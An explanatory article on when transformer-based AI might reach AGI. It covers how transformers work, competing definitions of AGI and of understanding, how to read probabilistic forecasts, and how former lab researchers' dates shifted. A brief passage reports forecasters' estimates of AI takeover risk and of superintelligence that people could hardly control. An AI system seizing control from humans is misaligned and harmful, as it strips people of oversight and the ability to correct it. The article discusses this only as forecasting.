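# When Could Transformer-Based AI Reach AGI, and Is Understanding the Right Test?

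## What do "AGI", "transformer-based" and "understanding" mean here?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks. Nearly all the leading AI systems of 2026 are built on the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. The people who build these systems disagree about whether such systems can become AGI, and how soon. Researchers who have left OpenAI, Google, Meta and other frontier labs (the companies that train the most capable general models) give dates ranging from a year or two away to decades away. The dates differ partly because these researchers interpret the evidence differently, and in good part because they use a few words to mean different things.

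OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said he personally believed it had reached AGI, but left users to decide whether Astra met the definition (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). When reporters asked whether this was a formal declaration, Brockman called AGI a "mission concept or spiritual concept", a phrase Siegler (2026) quotes with some mockery in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. To decide for themselves, users need to choose among several definitions of AGI.

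### How a transformer works

To process the sentence "Anna dropped the glass and it broke," a program first splits the text into tokens, which are often whole words and sometimes fragments. It replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers, and adds information about the token's position. At this stage the vector for "it" contains no information about glasses. By the last stage of the network, the vector needs to reflect that this "it" is a glass somebody has just dropped.

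The step that brings this about is attention. For every token the network computes three new vectors, a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's current vector by three tables of learned numbers. To update "it", the network multiplies the query for "it" with the key of each token so far, which yields one score per token. A high score marks a token as relevant. After some rescaling, a function known as softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1:

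weight of a token = e^(its score) ÷ sum of e^(score) over all tokens so far

Suppose "glass" scores 2, "dropped" scores 1, and the other four tokens ("Anna", "the", "and" and "it" itself) score 0. Then e² is about 7.39, e¹ is about 2.72 and e⁰ is exactly 1, so the sum over all six tokens is about 14.11. Dividing by that sum gives "glass" a weight of about 0.52, "dropped" 0.19 and each of the others 0.07. The network mixes the value vectors in those proportions and adds the mixture to the vector for "it", which now contains a good deal of "glass" and some of "dropped". In a real model, the scores are calculated from the learned tables, and a single layer does many such calculations in parallel with different tables.

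A small network then processes each vector separately. Attention and this second step make up one layer, and each layer's output is the next layer's input. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 96 layers and 175 billion learned numbers, or weights. The model uses the last token's final vector to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. After "Anna dropped the glass and it", that might be 40% for "broke", 25% for "shattered" and close to zero for "sang". A program picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole network again. A language model generates all its text by repeating this process.

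### From the bare network to a working system

A new transformer has random weights and produces gibberish. In pretraining, engineers run it over an enormous body of text and compare its predictions with the token that actually came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. If the model gave "broke" a 20% probability, the penalty is 1.61; at 50% it would be 0.69. After each batch of text, an automatic procedure adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty. Pretraining Astra used more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, at a single site in Texas, according to *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026).

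Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, describes large language models as systems trained to predict the next token from what came before. That is a fair account of pretraining, but a 2026 model also goes through other kinds of training. On its *GPT-6 Astra* page, OpenAI attributes the model to a combination of pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work. In reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, the model attempts a problem many times and a program marks each attempt, for instance by running the model's code or comparing its answer with a known one. Training then makes the tokens of the successful attempts more probable. Nobody has to write an example solution first. The model still produces one token at a time, but the probabilities now reflect what tends to lead to a right answer as well as what tends to follow in human text. Alignment training uses ratings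 of the model's behaviour to keep it within what users and developers intend. Axios reported that Astra was the first model for which OpenAI gave other models a significant part in supervising the training.

Much of the gain from reinforcement learning shows up in the chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. One pass through the model's layers allows only a limited amount of computation. Each token the model writes becomes input for the next pass, so writing two thousand tokens of reasoning gives it two thousand more passes and a place to keep partial results. The Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate form of scaling: developers can improve answers by using more computing power when the model runs, as well as through larger training runs.

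A surrounding program, known as a harness, can also give the model tools to run code, search the web, operate a computer or save notes. These can greatly affect results. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of reasoning problems meant to be unlike anything the model has seen, Forlini reports that Astra scored 66% with the benchmark's standard harness and 99.9% with an enhanced one. Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8%. Quoting a single score for Astra therefore means choosing which harness to count as part of the system.

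The model's weights normally don't change while people use it. What a user tells the model goes into its context window, the text it can process at once, and doesn't affect the next conversation unless a program stores it and feeds it back in. One of the main disputes about these systems is whether this prevents continual learning, which means lasting learning from experience after deployment.

The term "transformer-based" therefore covers a range of designs. Some developers change the network itself by replacing part of the attention. AI21 Labs' Jamba, released in 2024, has one attention layer for every seven layers of Mamba, a design that carries forward a running summary of fixed size instead of comparing each token with all the earlier ones. Developers could also add parts to the wider system. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) suggest that long-term memory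 might take the form of an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights as experience comes in. Such a model would still have a transformer at its core, but its weights would no longer be frozen.

So a sceptic who says that transformers will never reach AGI and an optimist who expects AGI from "the current approach plus memory" may be picturing the same machine. The broad definition is more useful. It defines a transformer-based system as a model with a transformer at its core, together with its later training, written-out reasoning, tools and memory. The narrow definition makes the sceptic's claim easier to defend, but the claim is then about something that no leading lab sells. Bakshi takes a position between the two, arguing that neither further scaling nor any single architectural advance can produce AGI. That argument doesn't rule out several advances together, and Genewein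 and colleagues write that the likely architecture of a human-level system is clearer than it has ever been, though not certain.

### Definitions of AGI

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". "Most" allows for jobs that people still do better, and "highly autonomous" excludes a system that needs a person to check every step. "Economically valuable work", read literally, includes nursing and plumbing. So even if a model with no body outperformed every office worker, whether it counted as AGI would still depend on how one measures the economy, and one could not determine that from a benchmark. OpenAI has also varied its wording, and *Our vision for the future of AGI* refers to systems "generally smarter than humans", with no mention of work. By 2026 the company was putting less weight on AGI, at least in the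 new statement of principles that heise online covered in *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026).

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a series of milestones. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) defines the Automated Coder, or AC, as the point at which an AI company would sooner lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. The choice is hypothetical, and the engineers may still be contributing when the milestone is reached. AC covers only software engineering, so it is a long way short of AGI. A later milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, is reached when a company would rather rely on AI alone for AI research than on a team of the world's best human researchers without AI.

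The group's nearest equivalent to AGI is Top-Expert-Dominating AI, or TED-AI, which is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) words this a little more strongly, as AI that is better than those experts, and describes it as AI that can automate all white-collar work. Both versions compare AI with the best person in each field, so a system that matched a good general practitioner, a competent solicitor and an average physicist would fall short in all three fields.

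Hendrycks and colleagues instead take a well-educated adult as their standard, and require an AGI to be at least as versatile and as skilled in its thinking as that person. They base their measure on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from about a century of test results. They take ten broad abilities from the theory, weight each at 10%, and adapt the kinds of task that psychologists set for people. A score of 100% is AGI. In October 2025 they published scores for two OpenAI models.

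| Ability (10 points each) | What the tasks require | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, usage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic through to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning on new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding and updating text, sound and images | 2 | 4 |
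| Long-term memory storage | Retaining new information from experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluent recall without invented facts | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating and reasoning about images | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Quick performance of simple tasks | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

These figures are out of date, since several generations of models have followed GPT-5, but the pattern is still instructive. Seven abilities improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5, on-the-spot reasoning most of all, while memory storage stayed at zero. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total depends on how the abilities are weighted. If vision and hearing are left out, GPT-4 rises to 34% while GPT-5 barely moves, to 59%. They also warn that a system could score 90% overall and still be crippled by a kind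 of amnesia, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. Pasting an entire codebase into the context window makes up for some of the missing memory, but they argue that it takes a lot of computation and fails on work that needs days or weeks of accumulated context.

Other definitions focus on how well a system learns rather than what it can already do. François Chollet, who created the ARC benchmarks, defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Bakshi builds on this, defining general intelligence as the ability to acquire and use competence in any domain, given enough time and information. By these definitions, a machine that can't learn has very little intelligence, however much it knows.

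Researchers using these different definitions can reach different verdicts on the same system, as they did with GPT-4. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) recounts that Microsoft researchers credited the model with a form of general intelligence in 2023 because it could solve novel tasks in mathematics, coding, medicine and law. On the ten-ability scale, it scored 27%. The two groups could agree about every answer GPT-4 gave and still disagree about whether those answers amounted to general intelligence.

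Aguilera Briones (2026) made this comparison more systematically in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, testing the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim passed under a performance-based definition but failed under the psychometric and skill-learning definitions and under Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI. It could not be judged under the economic definition without evidence that AI was actually replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, using evidence from 2024 and 2025, and the skill-learning result in particular looks dated. It relied on a best competition score of 24% on an earlier ARC test, and Astra has since scored 66% on ARC-AGI-3 with standard tools. The disagreement between definitions is harder to dismiss, because it follows from what each one measures.

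A hypothetical system could write better software than any engineer and outperform people in most paid occupations, but retain nothing from one day to the next. An AI company would probably give up its engineers before giving up this system, so it counts as an Automated Coder. It plausibly satisfies OpenAI's charter, but it cannot score above 90% on the ten-ability scale, so it is not AGI by that definition. Whether it is TED-AI depends on whether "virtually all cognitive tasks" includes running a research programme for three years and learning from the experience. Conversely, a system that scored 100% on the ten-ability scale would match a highly proficient adult but could still be worse than the best surgeon or mathematician, which would rule it out as TED-AI.

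### Three senses of "understanding"

None of the definitions so far includes understanding as a separate requirement, yet much of the argument about AGI is about understanding. Someone who asks whether a model understands "Anna dropped the glass and it broke" may mean any of three things.

Functional understanding is defined by what a system can do. A system that has it can explain why the glass broke, say what would probably have happened over a thick carpet, apply the same idea to a dropped phone, and object when the next sentence has Anna drinking from the glass. Tests can measure all of these abilities, but there is a persistent concern that the system has seen the questions, or near copies, in training. Hendrycks and colleagues advise evaluators to rephrase questions and check whether the system still performs well.

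An internal model is a structure inside the system that mirrors the structure of what the system deals with and that the system uses to produce its answers. For the glass, this might be a pattern in the network's vectors that differs according to whether the glass is whole or broken. If researchers found such a pattern, they could test whether the system uses it by changing it from "broken" to "whole". If the system then answered that Anna could still drink from the glass, they would have good reason to think the pattern mattered. If the answer stayed the same, the pattern might be a by-product. Test scores are only indirect evidence of an internal model, since memorised answers and a working model of the situation can produce the same score on a short test.

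The sense of understanding is the experience of something suddenly making sense, such as a proof or a joke. People have it when they have grasped something, but also when they only think they have, as when a student leaves a lecture confident and then fails the problem sheet. Whether a machine has experiences at all is a further question. A model writing "now I see" does not settle it, because that phrase is common in the human writing that models learn from.

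People can also understand in one of these senses without another. An experienced driver corrects a skid on ice without any moment of insight, and a student can feel enlightened by an explanation that is wrong. So the objection "it doesn't really understand" is incomplete until the speaker says which sense they mean. A counterexample from a test can answer an objection about function, but answering one about inner workings requires looking inside the network. It is far from clear what would answer an objection about experience.

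The definitions of AGI above depend almost entirely on what a system can do. OpenAI's charter and the AI Futures milestones focus on results, and Google DeepMind judges capability rather than mechanism. Hendrycks and colleagues test abilities separately, so that strength in one cannot make up for weakness in another, but they still judge what the system does. Anyone who withholds the label "AGI" until a system has an internal model or a feeling of insight is therefore adding a condition. Bakshi adds symbol grounding, which requires a model's tokens to connect to something in the world beyond other tokens. Such conditions may be justified, but they need their own arguments, and the forecasts discussed below leave them out.

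### How to read a forecast

In this field, a timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some milestone. The most informative kind is a probability distribution, which shows the chance that the milestone will arrive by 2028, by 2030, and so on. The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported that Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. If the Automated Coder hasn't arrived by then, the forecast will not have failed, because it included a 50% chance that the milestone would arrive later or never.

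The halves of a forecast on either side of the median rarely have the same shape, because the early half can't start before today while the late half stretches on for decades. In August 2026 Brendan Halstead, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, put 60% on an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035. His median therefore falls before 2030, but a headline giving only the median would leave out the 20% chance that the wait lasts beyond January 2035. The project told a reader that the late half is long partly because growth in computing power and human research labour slows further into the future, which spreads the remaining probability over more years.

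Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they hold only if some assumption does. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues said that the Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown, and gave a 35–65% chance of TED-AI before 2028. At 35% the median date lies after the start of 2028, and at 65% it lies before, so even this bullish statement does not amount to "AGI in 2027". To turn a conditional forecast into a plain one, the reader has to supply the missing part:

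P(by 2028) = P(no slowdown) × P(by 2028, given no slowdown) + P(slowdown) × P(by 2028, given a slowdown)

If the chance of TED-AI by 2028 is 50% without a slowdown and 10% with one, and the chance of no slowdown is 60%, the overall forecast is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 34%. The 10% and 60% are only illustrative, but they show how two people with identical views of the technology can publish forecasts of 50% and 34%, depending on how they account for politics.

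*AI 2027*, the story of rapid AI progress for which the group is best known, followed a timeline close to Kokotajlo's median when he began writing it, as Eli Lifland explained in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Lifland also pointed out that adding detail makes a story less likely. If a story has ten independent steps and each is 80% likely, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. A scenario can therefore honestly describe what its writers see as a typical future and still be very unlikely to come true as written.

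Finally, the wording of the milestone can shift a forecast by decades. Aguilera Briones cites expert survey results that give a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For the full automation of labour, which sounds like nearly the same milestone, the chance doesn't reach 50% until 2116.

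## What dates have researchers who left frontier labs given?

Many of the dates cited in arguments about AGI come from nine researchers who have worked at OpenAI, Google or Meta. Their views are worth hearing because they know the labs from the inside and no longer speak for them. But they also have interests of their own. Ilya Sutskever, Yann LeCun, François Chollet and Jerry Tworek have started AI companies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner runs an investment fund built around his forecast.

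| Person | Lab and year of leaving | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast | Do transformers suffice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | Google, 2023 | August 2025 | AGI | 5 to 20 years | Attached no condition about design |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | OpenAI, 2024 | June 2024 | AI that can do an AI researcher's job | "Strikingly plausible" by 2027 | Largely, with more computing power and better training |
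| Daniel Kokotajlo | OpenAI, 2024 | November 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Expects automated research to remove present limits |
| Ilya Sutskever | OpenAI, 2024 | November 2025 | AI that learns as well as a person | 5 to 20 years | No, something important is missing |
| Andrej Karpathy | OpenAI, 2024 | October 2025 | Agents that work like an employee | About a decade | Not as they stand |
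| Yann LeCun | Meta, 2025 | October 2024 | Human-level AI | Years, "if not a decade" | No, if that means language models |
| François Chollet | Google, 2024 | August 2025 | AI that learns new skills as efficiently as people | About 5 years | Not alone |
| Jerry Tworek | OpenAI, 2026 | January 2026 | None | No date in his leaving note | Doubtful |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI, 2021 | November 2026 | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, if nobody slows down | Assumes the current course of development |

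Only Kokotajlo's and Christiano's statements date from late 2026. The other seven come from January 2026 or earlier, before AI systems began producing hundreds of mathematical results, so any of those seven people might answer differently today.

Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays, in June 2024, two months after OpenAI dismissed him. He extrapolated from past growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency, and concluded that by 2027 models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. He calls this AGI. On the AI Futures Project's scale, it is closer to the Superhuman AI Researcher than to TED-AI, the milestone that covers virtually all cognitive work.

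Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, used to think AGI was 30 to 50 years off. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he called 5 to 20 years "a reasonable bet". Sutskever, OpenAI's co-founder and former chief scientist, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel the same range in November 2025, but for a system that can learn as well as a human and become superhuman through that learning. He expected the current approach to keep improving for a while and then stop.

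LeCun was still Meta's chief AI scientist when he said in October 2024 that getting all the necessary parts to work would take years, if not a decade. He objects to models that learn by predicting text, not to transformers as such. The alternative he has worked on learns by predicting abstract descriptions of images and video, and it also uses transformers for much of the processing.

Chollet has long been one of the best-known critics of the idea that bigger language models lead to general intelligence, and he favours combining neural networks with a search over small programs. But by August 2025 he had cut his estimate of the time to AGI from about ten years to about five, because newer models had begun to adapt to problems they had not seen before. Tworek, who led much of OpenAI's work on reasoning models, left in January 2026 to pursue research that he said was hard to do there. His leaving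 note contained no forecast, though he is often listed among the sceptics.

The last column of the table therefore explains less of the spread in dates than one might expect. Chollet thinks scaling alone won't produce AGI and still gives a date around 2030. Kokotajlo accepts that current systems have serious limits, including the huge amount of data they need, but thinks these limits will "melt away relatively quickly" once AI has taken over AI research. He and Sutskever could agree on every flaw in a 2026 model and still give dates many years apart, because Kokotajlo expects AI to make the missing discoveries.

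### Forecasts that moved

Kokotajlo has the longest public record of the nine. He joined OpenAI in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, he broke with the company in mid-2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, from January 2026, collects his medians from 2018 onwards. In April 2026, Kokotajlo and colleagues reported moving their TED-AI medians about a year and a half earlier, and the last row of the table below applies that shift.

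| When he said it | Median | What the date was for |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About 2070 | Parity of human and machine intelligence |
| Early 2020 | About 2050 | The same |
| November 2020 | 2030 | The "point of no return" |
| August 2021 | 2029 | AGI, loosely defined |
| December 2022 to January 2025 | 2027 | AGI; once, automation of 99% of remote jobs |
| February 2025 | 2028 | AGI |
| August 2025 | End of 2029 | AGI |
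| November 2025 | Around 2030 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | TED-AI |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | TED-AI |

The first two medians are reconstructions. In 2018 Kokotajlo put a 30% chance on human-machine parity by 2040, and his colleague Eli Lifland later guessed that this forecast "maybe" corresponded to a median of 2070. The third row gives a date for the point of no return, after which people can no longer change the outcome, rather than for AGI. That point might come before or after AGI.

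Between January 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved about three and a half years later. If "2027" means the middle of that year, he thought AGI was about two and a half years away in January 2025 and almost five years away twelve months later. He gave several reasons for the first step of this change. The main one was an argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gap between doing well on benchmarks and doing real work, though he added that the slowdown in pretraining had probably shaped his intuitions.

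In April 2026 Kokotajlo reversed course and moved his median forecast for the Automated Coder earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. He and his colleagues attributed the change to coding agents improving faster than they had expected over the previous three to five months. Kokotajlo had been particularly impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered his estimate of how long a task an AI must be able to handle before it can replace a company's software engineers.

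In August 2026 the dates moved slightly earlier again, according to Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. The update also changed an assumption behind the dates. The group had not been clear about whether its earlier forecasts allowed for governments or companies deliberately slowing AI down, and some members had allowed for it while others hadn't. From August, all the forecasts assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A small change between April and August could therefore reflect the new assumption as easily as new evidence.

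The shift in November was much bigger. In August Kokotajlo had put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029 at 50%. By 10 November everyone in the group thought one would probably arrive in 2027. Lifland and colleagues write that the largest influence was an estimate by METR, which measures AI capabilities, that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate. On 27 November Kokotajlo told Patel in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that full automation of AI research was "slightly more likely than not in 2027", but might come in 2028 or 2029.

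Much of this movement is what one would hope for from a forecaster who responds to evidence. But Kokotajlo's median moved about three and a half years later in one year and most of the way back in the next, which also suggests that the evidence constrains it only weakly. Any quotation of his dates should therefore include the month in which he gave them.

Christiano's forecast has shifted further, toward earlier dates. He led alignment work at OpenAI, helped invent training models on human ratings, and left in 2021. In 2023 the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Paul Christiano* episode described his timelines as "relatively modest", at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. In November 2026 he told Patel in *Paul Christiano* (2026) that there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. He meant systems much better than humans at almost everything, which people would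 have very little chance of competing with or controlling.

A 15% chance spread evenly over the seven years from late 2023 to the end of 2030 is about 2.3% a year, so one in three for a single year is more than fourteen times as high. The comparison is rough because the 2023 question set a more demanding test, an AI capable of building a Dyson sphere (a vast array of solar collectors around a star), and the new figure applies only if nobody slows down. Neither difference seems large enough to account for a factor of fourteen. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* that Christiano's view had changed because of METR's finding and hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems within about a month.

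The phrase "left a frontier lab" fits Christiano less well than anyone else in the table, because he recently joined OpenAI's board. He gave his forecast as a private citizen. He put the chance of superintelligence by November 2027 at one in three, so his median date is later than that, but he did not say how much later.

### Did Karpathy take back his decade?

Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who also ran Tesla's work on self-driving vision, gave Patel an interview in October 2025 that sceptics quoted for months. He objected to the industry's talk of a "year of agents" and said it would be more like a decade. By an agent he meant something like an employee or intern who could be given work. He thought the agents of the time couldn't fill that role because they lacked several abilities, including continual learning and reliable computer use, and that solving those problems would take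 about ten years.

Two months later, Karpathy tried newer coding tools and wrote that he had "never felt this much behind as a programmer". He compared the tools to a powerful alien device that had been handed around, and their effect on his profession to a magnitude-9 earthquake. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, sets this beside his earlier remark, and according to the episode summary, Karpathy "completely reversed his view".

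He reversed his view of coding agents, but the December post was about programming and gave no new date for agents that could take over a job. Wiblin doesn't report one either. Both remarks could be true if coding were the first kind of work agents could take over. Wiblin thinks this was roughly the situation in July 2026, when models finished day-long programming tasks but an AI running a café in Stockholm failed to order coffee.

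Even so, it would be strange if Karpathy's ten-year estimate hadn't changed at all. The abilities he found missing in October 2025 were supposed to matter for programming too, yet Wiblin observes that programmers began handing whole projects to agents without any visible progress on continual learning. That is at least some evidence that Karpathy's list of missing abilities was too long. A fair citation would date his estimate to October 2025 and add that coding agents surprised him soon afterwards. His words don't establish that in late 2026 he still expects AGI around 2035, or that he now expects it much sooner.

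Shortly after the interview, Karpathy wrote that his timelines were five to ten times more pessimistic than those at a San Francisco AI party, but that his original figure of ten years should count as a very bullish forecast for AGI.

### How 2034 became a date for AGI

Voss (2026) reported in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* that Kokotajlo had revised his median for AGI from 2027 to 2034. Both years are wrong, and the two errors arose in different ways.

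When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for AGI, but his median was 2028. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues explained the difference in a note they added to *AI 2027* (2025) that November. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and smaller chances in each later year. The most likely year is 2027, but the total chance is only 30% by the end of 2027 and doesn't pass 50% until 2029, so that year is the median. A story set in the most likely year will therefore tend to show AGI arriving before the median.

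The year 2034 came from a forecasting model that the AI Futures Project released at the end of December 2025. Several newspapers covered it in January. The website's default display used Lifland's settings, which assume slower progress than Kokotajlo's. The AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, the *Independent* and others had presented the default forecast as Kokotajlo's view. His median forecast for TED-AI that month was December 2030.

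The newspaper version at least applied 2034 to the right milestone, superintelligence. *Leading AI expert delays timeline for AI's possible harm to humanity*, The Gentle Light's summary of one of these stories, describes the year as a possible horizon. Voss repeats this in the body of the October article, but the headline and opening paragraph apply 2034 to AGI. The forecast was also out of date by then, since Kokotajlo had published shorter ones in April and August. The article also places Chollet at Google, nearly two years after he left.

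Together, the errors greatly distort Kokotajlo's forecasts. Between April 2025 and January 2026, his median for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Voss gives a delay of seven years. Someone who read Voss's version in October would also take it for Kokotajlo's current opinion, although his forecasts had been getting shorter for six months.

Reports can also exaggerate in the other direction. Patel introduced his November episode with Kokotajlo by saying that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". Kokotajlo's own claim at the start of the conversation was weaker. He gave the automation of AI research slightly better than even odds for 2027, and thought that a large acceleration would more likely than not follow. If those chances were, say, 55% and 75%, the chance of both would be about 41%, even before allowing for the time that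 the acceleration might need. Christiano's estimate was exaggerated less. He said the risk of an AI takeover in the next year looked "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", which is an order-of-magnitude estimate, but the headline gave it as "about 10%".

### What is left when the milestones match

Sam Altman, who stayed at OpenAI as chief executive, said in August 2026 that he expected the company to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. That is earlier than any date in the table, but it is also a forecast about what Altman will choose to call AGI. Within weeks, his colleague Greg Brockman was calling GPT-6 Astra AGI. Altman has a commercial interest in an early date, although Todd (2026) found in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

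Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists what people may mean by the time left, including the time until a system has a given ability, until AI has an effect in the physical world, until AI has taken over AI research, and until human decisions no longer matter. One person can have very different dates for such milestones. In January 2026, Lifland's median was early 2032 for the Automated Coder and January 2035 for TED-AI. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who often publishes forecasts, said on the Dwarkesh Podcast in August 2026 that he expected full automation of AI research around 2030 or 2031, and AI that beats every human at any job around 2033.

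Greenblatt also said that if he saw AI research fully automated, he would expect the later milestone within about a year, although his medians are two or three years apart. These claims are compatible because subtracting one published median from another doesn't reliably show how long a forecaster expects to wait between the two events. For example, research automation might be equally likely to arrive in 2029, 2030, 2031, 2033 or 2036, with the second milestone following two years later in the 2031 case and one year later in the others. The typical gap is then one year. But the second milestone arrives in 2030, 2031, 2033, 2034 or 2037, so the medians are 2031 and 2033, two years apart.

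With that in mind, the spread in the main table can be taken apart. Its dates run from 2027, for Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo, to 2045, which is the far end of Hinton's and Sutskever's ranges. That is 18 years. The two 2027 dates are for automating AI research, so they have to come out if the question is when AI will match people across the board. It is also fairer to compare forecasts that people made at about the same time. In the second half of 2025, five of the nine gave dates for something close to human-level general ability:

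| Person | Month in 2025 | Date implied |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet | August | About 2030 |
| Kokotajlo | November | Around 2030 |
| Karpathy | October | About 2035 |
| Hinton | August | 2030 to 2045 |
| Sutskever | November | 2030 to 2045 |

The earliest date is now 2030, and the spread has shrunk from 18 years to 15. Using the middle of Hinton's and Sutskever's ranges, about 2038, instead of the far end removes another seven years. This is a crude way to treat a range, but Kokotajlo's single dates are also the middle of a wide distribution, so it is closer to comparing like with like. Among the three who gave a single date, the spread is five years. Together, the two adjustments remove ten of the original 18 years, more than half of the apparent disagreement. Three of those years come from matching the milestones and the dates of the statements, and seven come from no longer comparing one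 person's best guess with the latest date in another's range.

The five milestones still don't match exactly. Sutskever's and Chollet's concern how well a system learns, while Karpathy's concerns whether it can hold down a job. At least one of the five forecasts has also changed since then. The AI Futures Project now gives TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, and Kokotajlo, its most bullish member, is presumably towards the upper end. This reopens a gap of about ten years with the answers Hinton and Sutskever gave in 2025, but nobody can tell how much of it is due to disagreement and how much to a year of news.

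A better test is to ask two people the same question on the same day, as Patel did in November 2026 with Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. He asked how likely it was that AI would improve itself to the point of surpassing every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. He doubts that AI systems can speed up AI research enormously without a matching increase in computing power, and changing the definitions would not resolve that disagreement. The two still agreed on more than Patel had expected. Erdil expects continued progress in 2027, including AI that can beat any game on Steam, the largest online store for PC games, and robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

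## How much weight do these forecasts deserve?

Researchers who have worked at a frontier lab have seen results, budgets and plans that the lab keeps private. METR's inspection of Anthropic gives some idea of what such access can reveal. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, a small METR team spent 11 weeks between August and October 2026 studying the company's staffing, computing power, employee surveys and performance figures for released and unreleased models. It also interviewed about 15 employees. The team's estimate of a doubled pace covers well-defined tasks. It ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the team analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when they included other labs' models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team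 found most informative, so outsiders can't do much to narrow that range.

A lab may also tell the public less than it tells an inspector. In August 2026, Anthropic's public risk report said AI had sped up research by a large amount, but less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Someone who read only the public statement could reasonably have assumed a factor of 1.3. METR called it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's mid-July models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

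### How quickly inside knowledge ages

Seven of the nine researchers in the previous section left their labs in 2024 or earlier. Their knowledge of how a lab chooses its experiments, or where its researchers get stuck, may still be useful, but their knowledge of unreleased models is long out of date. Kokotajlo and colleagues listed "experience at OpenAI" among the inputs to *AI 2027*, but Kokotajlo's experience there ended in mid-2024, and he later underestimated what was happening inside a leading lab. In August 2026 his version of the group's forecasting model gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up AI progress by 1.7 times or more in November. Lifland and colleagues then calculated from METR's report that the speed-up was about 1.7.

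People who still work at the labs have more up-to-date knowledge but are less free to share it. According to Astral Codex Ten, Kokotajlo could not speculate freely in public while he was at OpenAI, and the promised sequel to his 2021 scenario never appeared in those years. Christiano is an exception among the nine because his seat on OpenAI's board may give him current information.
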